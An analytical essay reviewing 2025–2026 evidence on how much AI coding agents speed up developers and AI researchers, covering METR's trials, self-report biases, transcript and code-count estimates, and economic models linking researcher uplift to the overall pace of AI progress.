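Most of the tasks in the first trial date from February and March 2025, when agents that could carry out a long job alone were just appearing. METR began a second trial that August, as developers were adopting these agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

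METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The change since the first trial, from developers taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, is easier to detect. If the two estimates are independent, a shift that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The comparison is rough because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they worked on different tasks.

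METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected AI to help most tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people, but it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason developers declined.

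Developers who did take part often withheld tasks from the study. The LessWrong developer had already done this in the first trial, with tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. By the second trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld tasks. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these.

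If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI reduces the time by 4% on seven of them and makes the other three ten times faster. All ten would take 40 hours without AI and about 28 with it, a saving of about 30%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will measure a saving of only 4%.

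Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. If an agent works on a task for 40 minutes and its user spends another 10 on it, the task takes 50 minutes from start to finish, but only 10 minutes of the user's time if they do something else while the agent runs. Some developers who ran several agents at once told METR that they found it hard to report their hours.

Another outside reanalysis used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks and between developers. AI reduced task time by about 6% over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the developer who gained most saved about 25%. If half the tasks and developers were missing from the sample, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving would be about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x.

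This calculation can't correct for the missing tasks, because it works only if they resemble some of the tasks in the data. One developer who withheld tasks expected AI to speed them up tenfold, far more than anything the trial recorded. Such expectations may be too high, as developers' expectations were in early 2025.

The slowdown has therefore probably disappeared, even for developers like those in the first trial. METR also thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

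A study can stop people from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training an already trained model further). They were randomly assigned to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone had AI, the pilot measures the gain from one model to a newer one and doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI.

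### Null results elsewhere

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such agents, reports that most controlled experiments have found that people finish tasks faster with AI, but a few found no significant difference or noted how much time people spent checking the output.

The most substantial null result concerns companies' output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of jobs that the firms finished and put into use rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%.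 Chen and Stratton also estimated the size of the jobs from job descriptions and other records, and found no increase.

They attribute the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's trials timed only the person making a change, so they would have missed any extra work for reviewers. The study is also limited because it assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend, and because it counts everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who never used them.

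Some of the unreliability METR saw in early 2025 persisted into 2026. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 test in which project maintainers judged changes written by recent agents. All the changes had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems, but the maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. Someone who relied on the tests alone would overestimate how much work the agents saved.

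### Feeling faster

The slowdown depended on the tools of early 2025, but the developers' mistake about it is a reason to be cautious about self-reports in general. After weeks of using AI on some tasks and not on others, they believed it had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had made their work take about a fifth longer.

It is more certain that the developers overestimated AI's benefit than that AI slowed them down. Even the most favourable end of METR's interval is a 2% increase in time, while the developers believed AI had saved them 20%. If the measured slowdown was due to chance and the true effect was zero, their estimate was still far too high.

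The developers forecast fairly accurately how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They overestimated how much time AI would save, but they could tell where it would help more. The slowdown shrank steadily as the saving they forecast grew, and it disappeared on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time. This is a reason to believe that the tasks developers withheld from the second trial were ones where AI helped more than usual, even if it helped less than they thought.

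Developers may have misjudged their speed because they confused it with ease. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of participants kept using Cursor after the trial. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter suggested that people judge their productivity by how they feel at the end of the day. A tool that makes a task slower but less tiring would seem productive by that standard, and it might still be worth using.

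The same mismatch had appeared with earlier tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites studies in which the first code-completion tools had little or no measurable effect, although developers thought well of them. But developers do not always overestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with the web-server trial, where Copilot users underestimated their gain.

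Self-reported speedups therefore can't be corrected with a standard discount. METR's developers believed AI had given them a speedup of 1.25x when the measured figure was 0.84x, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If the Copilot users' estimate of a 35% gain means 1.35x, they underestimated their measured speedup of 2.3x by a factor of 1.7. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported a median speedup of 3x. That would become 2x if they overestimated as much as METR's developers did, or about 5x if they underestimated as much as the Copilot users did.

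## What do measurements of coding agents in 2026 show?

METR could not repeat its trial cleanly because many developers would no longer work without AI, and nobody knows how much to discount people's reports of their own speed. In 2026, researchers and AI companies therefore turned to the records programmers leave as they work, such as transcripts of sessions with coding agents and the changes they merge into shared code. These records cover far more work than a trial and cost little to collect. But they lack a comparison group working without AI, so someone has to guess how long the same work would have taken by hand.

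### Guessing the time without AI

Amy Deng of METR estimated speedups from 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Deng measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. For example, someone who typed messages in 12 windows was counted as working two hours, so if the model estimated ten hours for the work, the task speedup was 5x. The seven people's speedups ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x.

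Deng regards these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. People use an agent on tasks where they expect it to help, and it doesn't speed up the rest of their work.

The model's estimates also seem too high. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by staff and found that they typically differed by a factor of two or three, with the model usually giving the longer time. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user just left the session. Because it was given one transcript at a time, it also missed cases where a later session undid the work or started it again. Several staff estimated their own speedup on a few days, and every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts. They may have answered cautiously because they knew how badly the developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their speed.

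Counting ten-minute windows could overestimate or underestimate working time, because a one-line message counts as ten minutes of work and half an hour spent reading an agent's code without sending a message counts as none.

The person with the highest speedup ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, and the other six ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so the results may leave out a gain from running agents in parallel. But one person's habits are weak evidence, and the extra jobs people start while they wait may be less important.

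Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to finished code. It took the changes that 41 core contributors merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how many hours each change would have taken one engineer by hand. It used the middle estimate, divided those hours among the days people worked on the change, and calculated each person's total for each day. A total above 24 hours is more work than anyone could do in a day unaided.

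| Quarter | Days of work in the data | Days with at least 12 hours' worth | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise from 2% to 8% over a year starts from only two days out of 101. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline, when about nine days in 1,000 passed the 24-hour mark. In the latest quarter about 69 days in 844 did, roughly nine times the earlier share.

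That increase is probably real, because the same models made the estimates for every quarter. The level is much less certain. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so using a different model could move many days above or below the threshold. Epoch AI also had to infer the working days from the dates on which people saved their code. An engineer who worked on something for a week and saved it once would seem to have done a week's work in a day, whether or not they used AI.

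Even in the latest quarter, on three-quarters of the days, contributors produced work that would have taken less than 12 hours unaided. They may have spent part of those days on things that don't show up in the Codex code, but the most productive days are clearly not typical.

### What workers report

The other cheap method is to ask people. METR surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates of the gain from AI were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. It asked about value in several ways, including how long respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. When asked about change over time, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

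Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did were probably keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated how much more valuable their work had become.

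Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a higher figure from a March survey of 130 of the company's research staff. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median was about 4x. The estimates covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the work that people take on just because it has become easy. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers can overestimate their gains.

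METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The poll of 130 people partly addresses the objection about sample size, but respondents still had to imagine a working month that none of them had experienced recently.

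In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who accepts that trade believes that 60 people with agents can do at least as much as 100 without them, a gain of 1.67x or more. The implied gain is smaller if colleagues get in each other's way, because losing 40% of them would then reduce output by less than 40%. The trade was also hypothetical. Still, the 1.67x figure is within the range that METR's respondents gave for value, and well below what Anthropic's staff said about output.

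### Code and completed tasks

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day has risen eightfold, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of it, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Success rates are a more relevant measure. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

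The speedup from an agent depends on its success rate and on how long the researcher spends describing tasks, checking results and dealing with failures. Suppose that describing and checking a three-hour task takes 15 minutes, and that the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At October's failure rate of 54%, the average task takes 15 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or 1.87 hours, a speedup of 1.6x. At March's rate, the speedup is 1.2x. If describing and checking take an hour, the speedup falls to 1.1x at October's rate and 0.9x at March's, a slowdown like the one METR measured in early 2025.

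These calculations are somewhat pessimistic, since a failed attempt may still produce something useful and agents finish other tasks with a little help. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents had succeeded in the previous six months.

The rise in success rates could overstate or understate the agents' improvement, because the tasks may have changed, as OpenAI warns. If researchers learned which tasks to give the agents, success rates could have risen without any improvement in the agents. But in OpenAI's September data, researchers handed over longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If that work also became harder, it would have lowered the success rate within each band.

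The results by type of work are more surprising, because agents did better at monitoring than at coding. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. At least for these two activities, agents are more helpful with another part of an AI researcher's job than with coding.

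OpenAI's figures for the use of agents are the most dramatic but the least informative, because they measure how much agents are used rather than what they produce. The median researcher's daily usage in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, four times the figure for mid-August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, describes the same trend. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But spending also rises when people switch to a more expensive model, and an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full workday. The Rundown AI notes that researchers who spoke to OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

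At OpenAI, researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and a team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. This is a small piece of evidence, but it doesn't depend on self-reports or a model's guesses. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Agents seem to be answering them, which saves time for both the people asking and the colleagues who used to answer.

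### Work that was never worth a week

Task substitution is probably the largest reason why time savings exceed gains in value. For example, a researcher might want a dashboard for her data that would take a 40-hour week to build by hand. She has never built it because it would save her only about three hours. With an agent, she builds it in one hour and spends the other 39 hours of the week on her usual work, unaided. The same work would have taken 79 hours without AI, so a study of her time would find a speedup of almost 2x. But the dashboard is worth three hours to her, so the value of her week rose from 40 hours' worth to 42, or 1.05x.

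Both figures are correct, and a method that estimates the time without AI will always produce the first. The judges in Deng's and Epoch AI's studies estimated 40 hours for the dashboard because they could not know whether anyone would have spent that long on it.

In Deng's study, one staff member reviewed eight finished pieces of work and judged that three and a half would not have happened without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. If they were worthless, a measured speedup of 4x would be a gain of only 2.1x. Deng also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

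Work that no one would have done without AI can still have some value. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. It is hard to imagine Anthropic assigning someone to this for four years, so the fixes were worth less than that much of an engineer's time, but customers who had been getting the errors presumably noticed the difference. The value of such work lies somewhere between zero and the value of the time saved, and estimating it more closely requires knowledge of the business.

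### Where is the extra software?

If programmers were producing several times as much value, people outside their companies should see more products, more features or fewer faults.

The amount of code has certainly increased. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. But a commit can be as small as one corrected letter, and an agent may save its work far more often than a person would.

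Merged changes are a stricter test, because someone has to accept them. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi counted them in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The monthly number in vLLM rose 21-fold, from 38 in 2023 to an average of 797 between January 2025 and June 2026. SGLang, which started later, had a 17.9-fold increase. The typical change did not get smaller, so people were not just splitting the same work into more pieces.

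But both projects also became very popular. The number of people contributing to vLLM each month grew by about ten a month and averaged 274 in the latest period. Extending that trend backwards gives roughly 70 contributors a month between October 2023 and May 2024, when the project merged about 135 changes a month. Since then, merged changes have risen almost sixfold and contributors about fourfold, so changes per person have risen by a factor of only about 1.5, far below 21. This estimate is rough, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

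Some of the programmers' time in the same two projects may be going into reviewing changes. Comments per merged change rose about fourfold in both, and Li and colleagues attribute only 15% to 20% of the increase to automated accounts. The count covers general discussion of each change but excludes remarks on particular lines, so it is an incomplete measure of review effort. Reviewers still accepted the typical change within about a day, but one in ten changes in vLLM took more than 16 days. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers merged more code.

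Counts of finished work are the evidence hardest to reconcile with large gains. Chen and Stratton found that firms wrote more code after adopting agents, but found no clear rise in the number of jobs they finished. Their data end in March 2026 and average over firms that were still learning to use the tools, so a rise may appear later.

There is also no good evidence that the missing gain went into quality. CircleCI found that fewer changes now merge successfully, which is evidence against it. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they were right, its quality had only just caught up. Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer on its old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. If other firms get similar results, automated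 review could reduce bugs and the queue for human reviewers, but a test on old code cannot show that users now encounter fewer bugs.

The objection therefore counts strongly against the claim that programmers in general have become three or four times as productive, but it does not rule out a gain in value of about 1.5x, part of which would go into internal tools and abandoned prototypes that outsiders never see.

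It is harder to apply to the AI companies, whose main product is a better model and not a larger quantity of software. The closest equivalent to counting their releases is to measure how fast their models improve, and METR estimated that Anthropic's were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on a discussion site, Grendel1209 (2026) takes OpenAI's November data as evidence against METR's conclusion that AI assistance explains most of this speedup. OpenAI's models are almost as good as Anthropic's, and its charts show code per contributor rising about eightfold, yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is a fairly weak reason for caution, because researchers who share limited computing power may use agents to run better experiments instead of more of them, and a count of experiments would not show that improvement.

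## How much does faster coding speed up AI research?

Suppose an AI researcher spends half her time writing code, and a tool lets her write it ten times as fast. If her mix of work stays the same, she gets 1.8x as much research done, by Amdahl's law. But because code now takes less time to write, she may test five versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which is best. The gain then depends on how well code can replace the rest of her work.

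### From code to researchers

Economists handle such questions with a *production function*, an equation that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common is the *Cobb-Douglas* function:

Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

Here Y is the research a person produces, C is the code she writes, N is the amount of other work she does, and β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. If β is one half, doubling the code and changing nothing else multiplies her output by the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

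The Cobb-Douglas function builds in one particular answer to how easily code can replace other work. A more general version, with *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), leaves that open:

Y = [β·C^ρ + (1−β)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

In this equation, σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with bicycle wheels and frames. At σ = 1 the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values one input can largely replace the other.

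If a tool makes coding g times as fast and the researcher divides her time as usefully as possible, her researcher uplift U is:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and at σ = 1 it reduces to g^β. For the researcher whose coding became ten times as fast, the uplift is 1.8x at σ = 0, 2.3x at σ = 0.5, 3.2x at σ = 1 and 5.5x at σ = 2. So even if we measured her coding speed perfectly, her uplift would still be uncertain by a factor of three.

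### Eight times as much code

In a July 2026 note, Kwa avoids this problem by starting from the amount of code people write instead of their speed. He uses the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. With half of research time spent on code, the Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

The CES function gives almost the same answer for a wide range of σ:

| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
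|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The amount of code researchers produce is enough to estimate the uplift, because it reflects both how fast they code and how much they want the code. Suppose researchers who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week now produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they cut their coding to about seven hours, so they must be coding 23 times as fast. They gain because they have 13 more hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they code for 33 hours and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. They then gain from the extra code but have less time for other work.

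The two gains are so close partly by luck. Kwa shows that σ has almost no effect on the estimated uplift when code output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift ranging from 3.5x to 8.5x as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. The method will therefore become less useful if code output keeps growing.

The result depends much more on β, which Kwa sets to one half for simplicity. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9x if researchers had spent 30% of their time on code, and 4.3x if they had spent 70%.

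The eightfold rise is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, because researchers already spent half their time on other work. Either researchers now use more code for each piece of research, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

### Reasons for a lower figure

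The second possibility, that AI writes more lines to do the same job, is the main threat to the estimate. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI allowed, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa uses a central figure of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and this cuts the rise in code from 8x to 4.4x. He also corrects for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code. That correction alone lowers the original estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and the two corrections together lower it to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

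He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones.

Some of the code may also be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have built a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. The CES function already accounts for the diminishing value of extra code, but not for people writing code just because it is fun, which would make the true uplift lower.

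Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree. In a comment Kwa includes, his colleague Nate Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the company has only about 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be 1.6x.

The 2.83x estimate could also be too low, because it includes only AI's help with code. If agents made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.2x. OpenAI's agents succeed more often at monitoring training runs than at some kinds of coding, so the estimate probably leaves out a real speedup in other work.

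### Experiments need computers

A more productive researcher has more ideas to test, but no more computers to test them on. Ryan Greenblatt deals with this by using another Cobb-Douglas function, which he sets out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

Pace of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both researchers' speed and their computing power would double the pace of research. If only the researchers speed up, a 2.83x uplift makes algorithmic progress 1.77x as fast, and doubling its pace requires an uplift of about 3.5x.

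Amdahl's law gave an uplift of 1.8x for the researcher at the start of this section. If all her colleagues had the same uplift, their company's research would go 1.4x as fast. Tenfold faster coding would therefore speed up research by only 40%, even though coding is half of the job. With the higher Cobb-Douglas uplift of 3.2x, research would go 1.9x as fast.

The weights are Greenblatt's judgement and he is unsure of them. He finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour too, and the choice makes a large difference:

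| Weight on labour | Pace of algorithmic progress at 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 10x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 2.7x |

Making every researcher faster speeds up research more than hiring extra staff. A company with ten times as many researchers would get less than ten times as much done, because the newcomers would duplicate work and need managing. AI agents that work in parallel may be more like extra staff than faster staff, so counting the hours they work could overstate how much they speed up research.

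### Can labour replace computing power?

Greenblatt's function sets the elasticity between labour and computing power at 1. This is a separate number from the elasticity between code and other work, and it is the subject of a longer argument. The next table keeps his weights as a starting point, holds experiment compute fixed and varies the elasticity:

| Researcher uplift | Pace if elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
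|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 1.9x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 3.5x | 4.8x |
| 100x | 2.2x | 13x | 35x |

The elasticity hardly matters at the uplift Kwa estimates for 2026, but at 100x, research could go about twice as fast or 35 times as fast depending on the elasticity. People who agree about the present can therefore disagree completely about what full automation would do.

Economists can try to estimate the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. If companies buy far more chips per researcher when researchers become expensive relative to chips, the two are probably good substitutes. Records from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 give an elasticity well above 1 by this method if one counts raw computation, but close to zero if one counts how many experiments a company could run at near the size of the leading models.

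A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose that over some years researchers' pay rises fourfold relative to the price of computation, and a company's computation per researcher rises 16-fold. The elasticity is then 2, because 4² is 16. But suppose that the leading models also grew 16-fold over the period, and that a test is informative only if it is a certain fraction of their size. Each researcher can then run only as many useful tests as before, and each test costs four times as much relative to pay. The number of useful tests per researcher did not change despite the fourfold change in their relative price, so the elasticity is 0.

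Whether computing power will hold research back therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which prices alone can't show. Both estimates also assume that companies buy the mix of chips and researchers that gives them the most research for their money. That is doubtful in years when they couldn't get as much of either as they wanted.

Company budgets are ambiguous in the same way. If the elasticity were well below 1 and chips kept getting cheaper, computing should take a shrinking share of research budgets. But Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This increase may not be evidence against a low elasticity, because experiments may have become larger and more expensive, and the total presumably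 also includes machines that serve customers.

It is also hard to separate the effects of labour and computing power, because the two have grown together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress with experiment compute as the only input, so slower growth in computing power would slow progress in proportion. A model that also included labour could fit the same steady history equally well. The two models would give different predictions only if one input departed from its usual growth, as labour may now be doing with the help of agents.

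### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research of every kind as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In the model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Jones cites earlier work he co-wrote on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That work implies an elasticity between tasks of about 0.5 for the median field.

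Jones assumes that machines of all kinds account for a third of a research budget. If they became infinitely productive at their present tasks, and the laboratory moved its money to the tasks that still limited its progress, research would go 2.25x as fast. If only half of those machine tasks were suitable for AI and the rest needed microscopes or particle accelerators, research would go 1.44x as fast.

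In his model, AI speeds up research far more by taking over human tasks. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of those tasks raises the maximum speedup to 4x, and automating 90% raises it to 225x. A tenfold speedup requires AI to do about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them.

His best argument for strong bottlenecks is historical. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. The elasticity of 0.5 is less well supported, because the earlier work estimated it from differences between the people on a team, not from changes in their machines.

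Jones thinks gains could be enormous in fields such as software design, where the work is almost all thinking, and modest in drug development, which needs slow physical experiments. AI research resembles both, because its experiments are software but take up scarce computers for days or weeks.

### Faster algorithms and faster progress

Everything so far concerns algorithmic progress. AI models also improve because companies train them on more and better hardware, and AI help with research does not directly speed that up. The pace of overall progress is a weighted average:

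Overall pace = a × (pace of algorithmic progress) + (1 − a)

Here a is the share of overall progress that normally comes from algorithms. Suppose each year's better algorithms are worth a fourfold increase in computation, and companies also double the computation they use for training. The combined gain is eightfold, or three doublings. Algorithms supply two of the three, so a is two-thirds. If algorithmic progress then goes twice as fast, algorithms supply four doublings a year and added computation still supplies one, for a total of five instead of three. Overall progress is then about 1.67 times as fast.

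Greenblatt also puts a at about two-thirds. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, supposes one half when he converts a 3.3x speedup in software progress into 2.1x overall. With Greenblatt's weight on labour, the uplift needed to double overall progress varies a good deal with this share:

| Share of progress from algorithms | Algorithmic pace needed to double overall progress | Researcher uplift needed |
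|---|---|---|
| One half | 3x | 7.4x |
| Two-thirds | 2.5x | 5.3x |
| Four-fifths | 2.25x | 4.4x |

Some recent evidence suggests that better algorithms account for a high share of AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some record-setting ones, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If small training runs can produce leading models, better methods must account for much of their capability.

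One of his comparisons, between three successive Claude Sonnet models, is harder to classify. The models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards. That stage also takes computation, so the improvement may not be purely algorithmic.

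Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a method that reduces the computing power needed for the final training run may have taken thousands of experiments to find. If he is right, a large share of progress comes from algorithms, which increases the effect of researcher uplift, but labour contributes only modestly to finding them, which limits that effect.

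### Anthropic's own figures

In April 2026, Anthropic stated that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. This fits the calculation. Kwa's central uplift of 2.5x, for the following months, gives 1.7x for algorithmic progress and, with Greenblatt's two-thirds, about 1.4x overall. Kwa compared Anthropic's statement with the 3.5x uplift that would double the pace of research. Since Anthropic was referring to overall progress, the fairer comparison is probably the 5.3x uplift that would double that.

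Anthropic also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4x, so a doubling would take about 40x. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, was very sceptical. On his weights, a 40x uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. The weight on labour would have to be about 0.25 for that uplift to produce only a doubling. He thought it more likely that the staff's 4x was mostly an impression, and guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55x, which would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

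Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In August it told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might be about to reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of overall progress plausibly due to AI.

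Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates researcher uplift by working backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She reasons that doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to go two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researcher uplift has to be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. She raises this to perhaps 10x because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, but self-reports have been both too high and too low before.

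An uplift of 4x to 10x in October is well above the 2.5x that Kwa inferred from code written in the spring. It also surprised Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Part of the gap is probably real growth in uplift, because agents improved over the summer and help with more than code. But some of the acceleration may have other causes.

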